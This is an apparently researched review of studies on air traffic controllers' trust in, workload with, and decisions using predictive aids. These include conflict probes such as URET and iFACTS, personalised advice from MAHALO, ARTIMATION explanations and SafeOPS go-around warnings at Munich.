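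Pilots can make better decisions if they know when an aid is less reliable, as well as how accurate it is overall. Suppose an aid has to tell ice on the wing from ice on the tail and is right 80 percent of the time. It is 95 percent accurate in three quarters of cases and 35 percent accurate in the rest. A pilot who knows only the overall figure should always follow the aid, and will be right 80 percent of the time. A pilot who can recognise the doubtful cases could do the opposite of what the aid recommends in those, and would be right 87.5 percent of the time. In practice, the pilot would more likely respond to the doubt by looking for other evidence, such as how the aircraft is handling.

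McGuirl and Sarter counted stalls as well as collecting opinions, so their result is more persuasive than a higher trust score would be. But the result depends on the aid producing a good estimate of its reliability. The JFK go-around model's scores, for example, were too high to be read as probabilities, so displaying them as confidence would lead controllers to trust the tool too much. Learned models can also give high scores in conditions absent from their training data, when a controller most needs a warning.

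### Advice in the controller's own style

People may also be more willing to accept advice that resembles what they would have done. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 16 controllers received advice on how to separate aircraft. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster.

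MAHALO, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, tried to use machine learning to produce advice tailored to each controller. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, but the results cover only 32 because two had faulty data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts unaided. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that did the routine work in a sector and suggested a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. They could accept or change the suggestion, and the Swedish controllers could also reject it.

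The advice followed the controller's own habits or those of the whole group, or came from an optimiser designed to keep aircraft apart with the least deviation from their routes. The researchers also varied how much the display explained. At the lowest level it showed only a line for the new heading. The next level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest also gave a written explanation with the planned distance between the aircraft. Each controller worked through all nine combinations with two different conflicts.

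| Conflict | Advice with the highest agreement ratings | Average change to the planned distance between aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | Personal 1.6, group 1.5, optimised 0.5 nautical miles |
| Italy, B | Varied with the level of explanation | No significant difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | Personal 0.7, group 1.5, optimised 2.0 nautical miles |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | Largest for optimised advice |

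Personal advice did well in Sweden but not in Italy. One reason is that the advice often wasn't very personal. The team had too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so it based the advice on patterns in how each one had solved the same conflict six times. Most controllers had been inconsistent, turning a different aircraft or leaving a different distance between aircraft from one attempt to the next. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice.

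The optimiser also behaved differently in the two countries. In Italy it planned to keep the aircraft 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart and gave its advice after 20 seconds. In Sweden it planned to keep them more than 10 nautical miles apart and took over a minute and a half. Across both countries, controllers tended to agree with advice they thought resembled their own solution. This pattern fits Westin and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but the Italian results show how hard it is to personalise advice in practice.

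More explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, and the trend was slightly negative. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers who could see the planned distance compared it with the distance they preferred. Those whose preference was close to the planned distance responded as well as before or better, while the others tended to change the advice more and rate it lower.

However, acceptance is a poor measure of calibrated trust. Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help controllers decide whether advice is suitable, even if they then reject it. Their experiment couldn't test this properly, because it had no condition in which the advice was deliberately wrong. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another MAHALO paper, uses a simple grid to describe advice that matches the controller's style as "doing the right thing".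 But a tool that copies a controller's habits will also copy the bad ones, so it will agree with the controller when a second opinion would be most useful.

### Do explanations help?

Another SESAR project, ARTIMATION, focused on explanations. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays with 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. (The abstract reverses these numbers.) The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and combines and alters these to look for better ones.

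The simplest display showed only the proposed paths and instructions. A second added a heat map with safe paths in green and conflicts in red. A third, the storyboard, showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest safe moment to act. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for up to a minute, drew their own solution and answered questions.

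Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated feeling confident with the tool at an average of 2.9 for the plain display, 3.2 for the heat map and 3.1 for the storyboard. They understood the advice better with the plain display than with the storyboard, and found the plain display more acceptable than the other two. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the plain display. Students were more divided, and some liked being able to use the heat map to find their own solution.

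Hurter and colleagues had only 21 participants and asked a single question about trust, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. A measure of brain activity that they associate with acceptance favoured the storyboard among experts, but the difference was not significant. The experts' reasons are more informative. They said that the plain display let them decide sooner, the heat map hid other traffic, and they would need training on the algorithm before they could trust it. Participants thought the explanations would be more useful in training and planning than in live control.

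Students trusted the advice more than experts did, and they most often said that a different proposal made them doubt their own. Experts tended to treat their own solution as the benchmark. The students' greater trust suggests that a tool could be riskier for new controllers, who are the least able to recognise bad advice. Two participants also warned that trainees who used the tool too early might imitate it before they had developed their own methods.

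### Checking advice under pressure

An explanation takes time to read, and controllers and pilots have the least time when the situation is most complicated. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) summarise several of their own studies of this problem in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*. In two of them, people could often judge when to follow an AI recommendation if the decision was easy. When it was hard, they followed wrong recommendations much more often, because the recommendation did little to help them understand the problem and they had nothing to judge it by. Over-reliance also grew with repeated use, even when people used the system only briefly each time.

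Zhang and colleagues interviewed professional pilots, who were less worried about opaque software than about software that would burden them when they were already busy. In a later study, pilots said they would not trust an AI blindly, but also rejected the idea of reviewing each of its recommendations. These two positions are hard to reconcile if the tool gives only a finished answer.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a different design for diversions, when a crew has to choose another airport. A table showed information about the surrounding airports and highlighted possible problems at each one as conditions changed. Pilots accepted the table more readily than a recommended airport, relied less on the AI when it was wrong, and decided about as quickly. They decided faster when they had both the table and a recommendation, apparently because they already knew enough to judge the recommendation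 without a separate review.

Zhang and Reicherts give the direction of these effects but not their size, and they are summarising their own work. Choosing an airport also allows more time than resolving a conflict does. Still, the design avoids a weakness of the ARTIMATION displays, where people had to study an explanation after the answer had appeared. A go-around tool could continuously show the gap to the aircraft ahead and whether the runway is still occupied. A controller who had been following this information would need little further explanation when the alert appeared.

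### How British controllers learn a tool's limits

Controllers already work with tools that are often wrong. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) studied how controllers do this by observing two British operations rooms and simulator training sessions, and by talking to 12 controllers for about an hour each. The research is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents for air traffic control.

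One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts one tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought a tool was right 90 percent of the time but took extra care in situations where it had misled them before. Procter and Rouncefield call this knowing the "contours" of trust in a tool, meaning where to trust it more and where to trust it less. Lee and See would call it good resolution and specificity.

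Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, describe how controllers check a doubtful output against past cases, their knowledge of how the tool works, and other tools. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone. For example, one conflict-detection tool works from the clearances controllers have issued. A controller who knows this can work out that it might not predict a conflict if a crew sets the wrong altitude, and can watch for that on the radar.

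Controllers share much of this knowledge with each other. British controllers work in watches, groups that keep the same shift pattern, and they exchange tips about which functions are useful and where they go wrong. Different watches use the same equipment in different ways. Controllers also adjust their trust in each other. They may use shortcuts and leave some agreements unspoken with a familiar colleague, but are more explicit and cautious with a new one. They can still work with someone they hardly know because they trust that person's training and qualifying tests. A new tool would start with only this institutional trust, since nobody on the watch would have worked with it.

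Interviews and observation can show how controllers deal with imperfect tools, but not how often they misjudge them. Procter and Rouncefield infer from the traffic's safety that these methods work, but separation rules, attentive colleagues and cockpit warnings also help keep traffic safe. Controllers can also learn the wrong lesson from shared experience. At Haneda, all three tower controllers had stopped expecting anything useful from the runway warning, and none of them noticed it when it was correct.

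The British controllers and Skitka's students both knew that their tools made mistakes, but the controllers had learned which situations to be careful in. The students had no warning of which instructions would be wrong, so they would have had to check every one.

### Learning about rare failures

It is less certain that controllers could learn the limits of a learned model in this way. The JFK results give a rough idea of how much experience they would get. If the model performed in service as it did in the test, it would give about 500 false alerts a year at its threshold for 10 nautical miles and miss about 63 go-arounds. A controller who handled a tenth of the arrivals would see about 50 false alerts a year but only 6 misses. That may be enough to judge how far to trust an alert, but it is not enough to judge how far to rely on the tool when it gives no alert, especially if the 6 misses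 had different causes.

Long periods without a failure prove less than people may think. If a tool fails with probability q each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

q ≈ 3/n.

If a tool makes 30 predictions in strong crosswinds and all are correct, a controller can be reasonably sure only that it fails less than about 10 percent of the time in those conditions. A JFK controller who handled a tenth of the arrivals would see around 77 go-arounds a year in all weather, so even 30 cases in strong crosswinds could take more than a year to collect.

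Controllers can judge the reliability of a go-around prediction tool fairly easily, because they see within minutes whether the aircraft landed. When a conflict probe predicts that two aircraft will come too close, the controller usually turns one of them and so never finds out whether the prediction was right.

Controllers can also understand how the older tools fail. A straight-line projection will be wrong for turning aircraft, and in the same way next year. A learned model might do badly with some combination of wind, aircraft type and traffic that nobody on the watch would recognise as a pattern. If the developer retrains the model, it may improve in some situations and get worse in others, so some of what controllers have learned about it will be out of date.

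The organisation that runs the tool can gather more evidence about its reliability than any single watch of controllers. It can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, work out precision and recall for each runway and type of weather, and tell controllers where the tool does worst. It can repeat the analysis after every update. Where there are too few cases to judge the tool's reliability, it can tell controllers so or switch the predictions off.

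Controllers would need to practise handling the tool's failures. A general warning is unlikely to be enough, since Skitka's students had one and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Procter and Rouncefield recommend training controllers in an AI agent's strengths and weaknesses. Simulator sessions could include cases in which the tool misses a go-around or gives a wrong prediction with high confidence. Instructors could also teach a specific check for each known weakness, such as looking at whether the previous aircraft has left the runway. Some ARTIMATION participants suggested using the detailed explanations in training and a plainer display in live work. None of these studies tested whether such training helps controllers match their trust to the tool's reliability, and it can cover only known failures.

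For the others, controllers have to notice the problem without the tool's help, which requires skills they may lose if they mostly rely on the tool. British controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield suggest that controllers who supervise AI agents should keep controlling traffic themselves and rotate between roles. With a tool that only gives predictions, controllers could also work some shifts with its display off, so that they keep forming their own expectations about which aircraft will land.

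## Do predictions lighten controllers' work and change their decisions?

Controllers may be as busy with a predictive tool as without it, even if they know exactly how far to trust it. A conflict probe that predicts two aircraft will come too close in 15 minutes can affect workload in three ways, which can occur together. It reduces work if it saves the controller from searching the traffic for such pairs. If the controller would have spotted the pair ten minutes later anyway, the probe only moves the work earlier, which still helps if traffic is lighter now than it will be then. If the controller spends the saved time checking the probe's predictions, monitoring replaces searching.

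### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person, relative to that person's capacity. An experienced controller may handle twelve aircraft easily in clear weather but be overloaded by the same number in a thunderstorm. The number of aircraft is therefore a poor measure of workload, and researchers use several others.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
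|---|---|---|
| Ratings during the task | A number the controller enters on a keypad every few minutes | The busiest moments, when the controller may answer late or not at all |
| Ratings after the task | Answers to a questionnaire, often NASA's Task Load Index | Short peaks, which people forget or average out |
| Secondary task | How well the controller does a minor extra task | Effort by people who neglect the extra task, or protect it at the expense of the traffic |
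| Counts of actions | Radio calls, instructions and computer entries | Watching and thinking that lead to no action |
| Physiological signals | For example, blood oxygen at the forehead | The cause, because stress or movement can also change the signal |

Counts of controllers' actions are especially hard to interpret as a measure of workload when a tool changes what controllers do. Instructing one aircraft to make an early, easy turn can be less work than watching a pair for three minutes to see whether they will conflict, but only the turn adds to the count. This also matters for the SafeOPS tests of go-around predictions.

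Simulators can also underestimate workload. *Using workload data to manage the deployment of change* (Turley and Janes, 2015) describes how NATS replaced paper flight strips with an electronic system at its Prestwick centre, then had to withdraw it temporarily, partly because of controllers' workload. Traffic that would have meant a high workload in the real control room had felt less demanding in the simulator, where, for example, no telephone calls interrupted the planning controllers.

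NATS collected more than 18,000 workload ratings from live operations over 18 months. It also asked controllers to rate their situational awareness, or how well they could keep track of and anticipate traffic. At similar levels of workload, controllers reported unsatisfactory awareness more often with the new system than with the existing one, a difference that workload ratings alone would not have shown.

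When NATS reintroduced the system, supervisors kept workload low to moderate and a second team stood by with paper strips. Controllers rated their awareness as good or better 90 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent before the change. This comparison probably makes the new system look better than it should, since the earlier ratings likely included busier periods. The ratings helped managers decide when they could safely allow more traffic, but managers couldn't use them to tell whether the system reduced workload, because supervisors were deliberately keeping it down.

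### How a conflict probe looks ahead

The conflict probe has a long record in experiments and live operations. Bolic and Hansen (2002), in *Assessing URET Benefits for Airspace Users*, explain how the American probe, the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), works. It converts the route in a flight plan into coordinates, then uses the planned altitudes and speeds, the performance of that type of aircraft, and wind and temperature forecasts to predict the aircraft's position at each moment of the flight. It also sets limits on how far the aircraft may stray from that position. If radar shows the aircraft outside these limits, URET builds a new trajectory from the aircraft's actual position and checks again for conflicts.

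A red alert means the predicted paths come too close. A yellow alert means they come too close only when the software allows for the aircraft straying from those paths within their limits. Controllers can also enter a change of route or altitude, called a trial plan, to see whether it would cause a conflict before they give the instruction.

Small errors grow the further ahead a tool predicts. If the wind forecast is wrong by 10 knots, an aircraft will be about a third of a nautical mile from its predicted position after 2 minutes and more than 3 nautical miles away after 20. *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013) lists wind forecasts among the outside factors that limit these tools' accuracy. Climbs add uncertainty because the software may not have the aircraft's weight or the time when the crew will start to climb.

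For example, suppose that two aircraft at the same altitude need 5 nautical miles of separation and the probe predicts that they will pass 8 apart. Suppose also that errors in this distance are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 nautical miles for each minute of lead time. Five minutes ahead, the standard deviation is 1 nautical mile and the chance of lost separation is about 0.1 percent. Twenty minutes ahead, they are 4 nautical miles and about 23 percent. If the probe instead predicts at 20 minutes that the aircraft will pass 2 nautical miles apart, they still have a 27 percent chance of staying separated without a controller's help.

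Although URET holds back alerts for less likely conflicts, most of a probe's alerts may still be false. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, calculated the precision of the FAA's later probe (the share of its alerts that were correct) from tests on recorded traffic. Engineers had shifted the times of real flights to create conflicts, since controllers had already resolved most of the original ones. Precision rose from about 10 percent to 20 percent on Washington traffic with the best of 30 new settings, and from 12 to 25 percent on Chicago traffic. These figures depend on how many conflicts the engineers created.

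At 10 percent precision, a controller has nine false alerts to check for every real conflict. Some of the false alerts may be close passes that the controller would want to watch anyway. The others add work unless the controller can dismiss them at a glance.

### When the aid makes mistakes

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested a conflict-detection aid with experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a planned system in which pilots would share decisions about separation. When the aid was reliable, it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one conflict better without it. With the aid, they had probably searched the traffic less thoroughly because they expected it to do the searching. But a single conflict is weak evidence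 of how much worse people do when an aid fails.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied traffic in which some aircraft manoeuvred freely and controllers were not responsible for them. Controllers detected conflicts sooner and more accurately with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance was significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. It was slightly worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that gave false alerts, though the difference was only marginally significant.

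An imperfect aid may still be better than none. Rovira and Parasuraman published a journal article on imperfect aids in 2010, from which Rein and colleagues calculated how certified controllers performed with each aid compared with no aid:

| Type of error | Conflicts the aid detected | Alerts that were correct | Change in performance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed conflicts | 67% | 100% | +0.07 |
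| False alerts | 100% | 75% | +0.49 |

The last column gives effect sizes in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. Only the second effect was statistically significant. The direction matches that found in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments with student pilots.

The near-zero effect in the first row could hide a large loss. For example, controllers who detect 90 percent of conflicts unaided might, with the aid, detect 98 percent of the two thirds it flags but only 74 percent of the third it misses. Their average would still be 90 percent, but they would miss conflicts they would have seen unaided, and without an alert these would be harder to catch in time.

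### Is there a minimum reliability?

The FAA wanted to know how accurate a probe had to be before controllers would benefit from seeing its alerts on their main radar display. Rein and colleagues combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies in which people worked with and without an imperfect aid. Reliability here means overall accuracy, so correct silences count. The line that best fitted the results was

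d = 7.11R − 4.64,

where R is reliability and d is the gain in performance in standard deviations. The gain is zero when R is about 0.65, so an aid would begin to help at 65 percent reliability.

That threshold is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explains only about a quarter of the variation in the results. All nine results in which people did worse with the aid came from two studies by the same research group. Without those studies, there would be no reliability level below which the aid did harm. Only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control, and most tested non-experts. Experienced controllers may gain less from an aid because they already detect most conflicts.

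The threshold is even harder to apply to a conflict probe, because the probe's reliability depends on whether the count includes cases where it correctly gave no alert. On the Washington traffic, its best reliability was 96 percent with those cases, far above the threshold, and 19 percent without them, far below it. Many of those cases involved aircraft that no controller would have worried about, such as pairs 24 nautical miles apart. But leaving them all out gives the probe no credit for correctly not alerting on close passes that look dangerous. Precision would be easier for controllers to understand, but Rein and colleagues could not establish a minimum for it because the studies showed no reliable link between precision and performance.

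### Moving the probe to the radar display

An American en route sector often has two controllers. The radar controller talks to the crews, and an associate controller plans ahead using a second display. The FAA put the conflict probe on the associate's display, so radar controllers working alone seldom looked at it when they were busy.

Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, tested the effect of also showing the alerts on the radar display. Eight controllers each worked a high-altitude sector alone in twelve 50-minute runs. Traffic rose and fell between 33 and 125 percent of the level at which the FAA's system warns that a sector may become too busy. Setup errors spoiled the planned comparison of reliability levels, so the researchers concentrated on six of the runs.

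The controllers used the probe only when it was on the radar display. Its alerts then helped them correct their own mistakes, and the average time between a poorly chosen altitude instruction and a corrected one fell by more than half. This change in behaviour is useful because controllers can fix the problem while there is still plenty of time.

The results for workload were less clear. Blood-oxygen measurements suggested that controllers worked less hard when the probe used an improved algorithm, and they reported fewer nuisance alerts and less distraction. But radio calls and computer commands showed few differences large enough to matter in practice. Perhaps the better algorithm saved mental effort without changing how many instructions the traffic needed. With eight participants, the difference in blood oxygen may also have been due to chance.

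Observers watching the controllers thought that alerts on the radar display reduced situational awareness, because controllers reacted to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves. The controllers may therefore have fixed mistakes sooner but known less about the rest of the traffic. All eight controllers came from the national user team for the FAA's en route system, and others might be less willing to use a new feature. Earlier simulations in the same programme had found that putting the probe on the radar display neither improved nor worsened performance substantially.

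### Doing more, and failing harder

MITRE, the research organisation that developed URET, worked on an extension that would rank possible solutions to a conflict, so the software would help controllers choose an action as well as analyse information.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each outcome they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if the outcome always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls.

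| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually improved normal performance and made breakdowns harder to handle. As automation increased, workload ratings fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relationship to it in four. Automation can add work if people have to set it up, interpret its output and check it.

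One of the 18 experiments used a simple air traffic simulator. According to General Aviation News (2009), Arathi Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use it with one of four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had used higher levels were less able to detect collisions.

Onnasch and colleagues found the most harm when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this line, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of those experiments measured this, both by a team that included Onnasch, so the result is not a strong reason to let a probe predict conflicts but leave the solution to the controller. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

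Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in complex work. They think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and can behave in ways nobody could deduce beforehand. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the exact correlations. But what observers saw in the FAA simulation is consistent with the main concern, that people are less ready to take over work they no longer do.

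NASA's *A Controller-in-the Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* tested a plan in which software on the ground detected and resolved conflicts and alerted the controller only to those it deferred. The controller monitored the software and handled the deferred conflicts. Under such a plan, low workload during normal operations would be weak evidence of safety. Researchers would need to measure how quickly controllers understand an unfamiliar conflict when the software hands it over.

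### URET in American control centres

MITRE installed the first URET prototype at the Indianapolis centre in 1996, and controllers at that centre and Memphis were using it daily by the end of 1997. By December 2006 it was in all 20 of the FAA's en route centres, according to AIN (2006). It let controllers plan routes more strategically by testing a change against traffic many minutes ahead instead of waiting for a conflict to appear on radar. From July 1999 they could send a conflict-free trial plan to the main computer with a mouse click, which meant less coordination work and less handling of paper strips.

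Controllers then approved more shortcuts. According to FAA figures cited by Bolic and Hansen, route changes at the two centres during busy hours saved about 500 nautical miles a day per centre in May 1999, and a year later they saved more than 4,000. Yet the average extra distance that aircraft flew within each centre, compared with a straight line, rose slightly over the same period, from about 5.5 to 5.8 nautical miles per flight at Indianapolis. These savings show that controllers changed their decisions, but not that flights became shorter overall.

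Bolic and Hansen, working at the University of California, Berkeley, looked at entire flights instead. They compared flights through the two centres with flights elsewhere, before and after the link to the main computer. Their model adjusted for differences such as delays across the country. It gave these average changes in minutes per flight, from each month of 1999 to the same month of 2000:

| Month | Departure delay | Time in the air | Total flight time |
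|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| March | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| April | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| May | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| June | −2.8 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| July | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

The totals also include small changes in taxi time. July is a rough check because the link was already working for most of July 1999, and that month had the smallest change, as expected.

Most of the saving came before take-off. Bolic and Hansen suggest that controllers who could see further ahead imposed fewer spacing restrictions, so fewer aircraft had to wait on the ground. Controllers may also have found it easier to reroute flights around storms. If so, a planning tool for en route controllers reduced delays at distant airports, and a study limited to those controllers' sectors would have missed most of the benefit.

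But the estimates don't isolate the effect of the predictions. Both centres already had URET in the first half of 1999, so the comparison mostly measures the new link and longer hours of use. The weather also differed between the years. The largest apparent savings came on days with severe delays, when local storms could easily have affected one group of flights more than the other. In a simpler comparison of average times between cities, the change in airborne time was not statistically significant.

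Between the two periods, the average traffic count fell from 397 to 383 at Indianapolis and from 322 to 319 at Memphis. These drops were small, so lighter traffic is less likely to explain the savings. But with no increase in traffic, the study can't show whether controllers could have handled more flights with the same effort. Bolic and Hansen note little evidence of such a productivity gain, partly because the radar controller still had no such tool.

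Aviation Today (2003) reports that airlines saved roughly $18 million a year from more direct routes and fewer altitude restrictions at the two centres. These changes could increase controllers' work if they made traffic less orderly.

The safety evidence for URET came mainly from replaying past errors. When aircraft had been converging for some time, the probe would have alerted the controller early enough to prevent the loss of separation. When a controller had just given a bad instruction, the alert would have come too late, though the controller could have found the problem by testing the instruction in a trial plan first. The replays don't show how often controllers would have noticed the alerts or taken the time to run a trial plan.

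### iFACTS in Britain

NATS introduced a similar set of tools, iFACTS, at its Swanwick centre at the end of 2011. Controllers had previously projected aircraft paths in their heads and kept notes on paper strips. With iFACTS, they can look as far as 18 minutes ahead and test a new level, heading or speed before giving the instruction. The system also warns them if an aircraft deviates from its clearance.

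NATS reports that British airspace capacity rose by an average of 15 percent in 2012, and by up to 40 percent in some sectors, without more operational staff or redesigned routes. It says the delays it was responsible for averaged 1.4 seconds per flight that year, the lowest since records began in the mid-1990s. NATS (2015) also says that iFACTS helped improve safety significantly in its first year, but gives no figures.

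The delay figure is a measurement, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from iFACTS. According to FlightGlobal, the system was due to arrive together with electronic strips, so any gain could have come partly from easier record-keeping. NATS doesn't explain how it calculated the capacity increase. Capacity is a limit that managers set on traffic, so a higher limit shows that they expected controllers to cope with more aircraft. That is weaker evidence than a comparison of workload at the same level of traffic. The safety improvement is still only the operator's claim.

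If the capacity figure is right, controllers may have been about as busy as before. Increasing traffic by 15 percent, from 20 aircraft to 23, raises the number of pairs that could conflict by a third, from 190 to 253. A probe can check every pair almost instantly, so it makes sense that controllers who use one can manage more traffic. But they also have more crews to talk to and more instructions to give. The more of the saved effort an organisation uses to accept extra flights, the less is left to make its controllers' shifts easier.

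Turley and Janes write that NATS also applied its workload and awareness ratings to iFACTS and avoided the overloads of earlier projects. This is evidence that NATS managed the introduction carefully. But their article includes no iFACTS ratings, and telling whether the tools made the work easier would require a comparison at equal traffic.

### Predicting congestion at Schiphol

Airport ground controllers could also use predictions to plan ahead. In *Improving a final layer of safety for airport tower ground operations*, the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR describes its November 2018 simulation of the tower at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. One tool used each aircraft's position, speed and heading to warn ground controllers of possible collisions on taxiways and in parking areas. Another used planned gates, runways and taxi routes to predict busy areas, or hotspots, up to 15 minutes ahead.

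A controller who saw a hotspot coming could direct traffic differently, for example by rerouting an aircraft. This would move work earlier and might prevent a conflict altogether. The controller could instead change the collision warning's settings inside the hotspot to avoid nuisance alerts where many aircraft would be close together, but this would make the warning less sensitive in the area where NLR assumed collisions were more likely.

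NLR planned to find out which option controllers preferred and whether the adjusted warning still came early enough to prevent a collision. It published this account before analysing the results, so the account gives no evidence that hotspot predictions reduced workload or prevented conflicts.

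## What happened when controllers were given go-around predictions?

SafeOPS, the European research project on go-around prediction, tested warnings with five tower controllers between June and August 2022. The controllers handled simulated traffic at Munich airport, sometimes with a warning that an arriving aircraft would go around. These exercises are probably the closest anyone has come to testing a learned risk prediction with controllers, although the researchers scripted the warnings instead of running the model.

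### A go-around behind a departure

When a busy airport uses one runway for both landings and take-offs, controllers fit a departure into each gap between arrivals. If the next arrival goes around just after the departure lifts off, both aircraft climb in the same direction, and the arrival quickly catches up. In the case SafeOPS chose, their published routes also conflict, because both go straight ahead and then turn left.

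In cloud, the controller can't see a go-around begin, and the crew will get the aircraft climbing safely before they radio the controller. Abate and Humm (2022), in *D3.2 Integrated risk framework*, write that this call may come several tens of seconds after the go-around starts. The controller then has very little time to separate that aircraft from another and agree their new routes with the next sector's controller.

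Controllers could avoid the problem by leaving enough room for a go-around behind every departure, but the airport would then handle far fewer flights. With a good prediction, they could leave the extra room only when they were likely to need it.

### What the model could predict

The SafeOPS team trained its model on nearly two years of aircraft position broadcasts and weather reports. The Munich data contain 227,044 approaches, of which 646 (2.85 per 1,000) ended in a go-around. The model's inputs include the aircraft's speed and height, its distance from the runway centreline, the wind and the time since the last departure. It classifies each flight as a go-around or a landing when the aircraft passes set distances from the runway.

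The precision and recall below come from Beller, Özer and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*. The last three columns show the results if these rates held for all 646 go-arounds.

| Distance from runway | Precision | Recall | True alerts | False alerts | Go-arounds without an alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 nautical miles | 0.88 | 0.34 | 220 | 30 | 426 |
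| 4 nautical miles | 0.87 | 0.21 | 135 | 20 | 511 |
| 6 nautical miles | 0.91 | 0.08 | 50 | 5 | 596 |

The published rates are consistent with a test set of only 129 go-arounds, with 50 alerts at 2 nautical miles (44 correct), 31 at 4 (27 correct) and 11 at 6 (10 correct). With only 11 alerts at 6 nautical miles, the true precision at that distance could be anywhere from about 59 percent to nearly 100. *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept* (Beller, Kurth and colleagues, 2022) reports a precision of 78 percent at 6 nautical miles at the project's second airport.

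The team chose high precision because controllers in its workshops wanted to avoid nuisance alerts. The controllers worried much less about go-arounds the tool failed to predict, which they thought would leave them no worse off than they are today. The JFK model's developers chose the opposite balance, with recall above 90 percent and precision below 60 percent.

As a result, a go-around is only slightly less likely when there is no alert. If the Munich model gives no alert at 4 nautical miles, the chance falls from about 2.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 approaches. Beller, Kurth and colleagues warn that controllers must not treat the lack of an alert as a forecast that the aircraft will land.

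### What controllers did with the warnings

The simulator ran on an office laptop. A television in a conference room displayed an imitation radar screen with one arriving and one departing aircraft. The controller gave instructions aloud, and an operator entered them.

Each run began in simulated cloud, with the arrival 7 nautical miles from the runway at 135 knots and the departure waiting beside the runway. In some runs the arrival went around 0.9 nautical miles out, where the controllers expected the two aircraft to come closest. In runs with a warning, the arrival turned red on the screen at 6, 4 or 2 nautical miles out. At 135 knots, that is about 136, 83 or 29 seconds before the go-around.

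In the table, actions are the controller's instructions, clearances and calls to the next sector. The number in brackets is how many of these the controller made after a go-around had begun and while both aircraft were in the air.

| Case | Closest distance in the air | Separation kept | Arrival lands | Departure uses its gap | Actions |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---:|
| No warning, landing | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 (0) |
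| No warning, go-around | 3,579 m | No | No | Yes | 6 (3) |
| 2 nautical miles, true | 3,837 m | No | No | Yes | 6 (3) |
| 2 nautical miles, false | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 (0) |
| 4 nautical miles, true | 4,514 m | Yes | No | Yes | 4 (1) |
| 4 nautical miles, false | 4,514 m | Yes | No | Yes | 4 (1) |
| 6 nautical miles, true | 5,482 m | Yes | No | No | 5 (1) |
| 6 nautical miles, false | – | Yes | Yes | No | 3 (0) |

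Without a warning, the aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other with less than 300 metres of height between them, so they lost separation. The controller turned the arrival south, told the departure to continue straight ahead and called the next sector.

The warning at 2 nautical miles did not change how controllers handled the go-around. They normally cleared the departure for take-off when the arrival was 2.7 nautical miles out, so the departure was already on its way when the warning came. Beller and colleagues attribute the slightly larger distance to experimental imprecision. The controllers still expected such a late warning to improve their awareness of the situation.

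When the arrival was 4 nautical miles out, the departure was on the runway but did not yet have a take-off clearance. Controllers held it there, which blocked the runway, so they had to order the arrival to go around. They released the departure once the arrival had turned away. The aircraft were more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were within 3 nautical miles of each other horizontally.

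When the arrival was 6 nautical miles out, the departure was still beside the runway, and controllers held it there. They cleared the arrival to land and waited to see whether it would go around. Holding the departure kept the two aircraft well apart if the arrival went around, but the departure missed its gap to take off whether the prediction was right or wrong.

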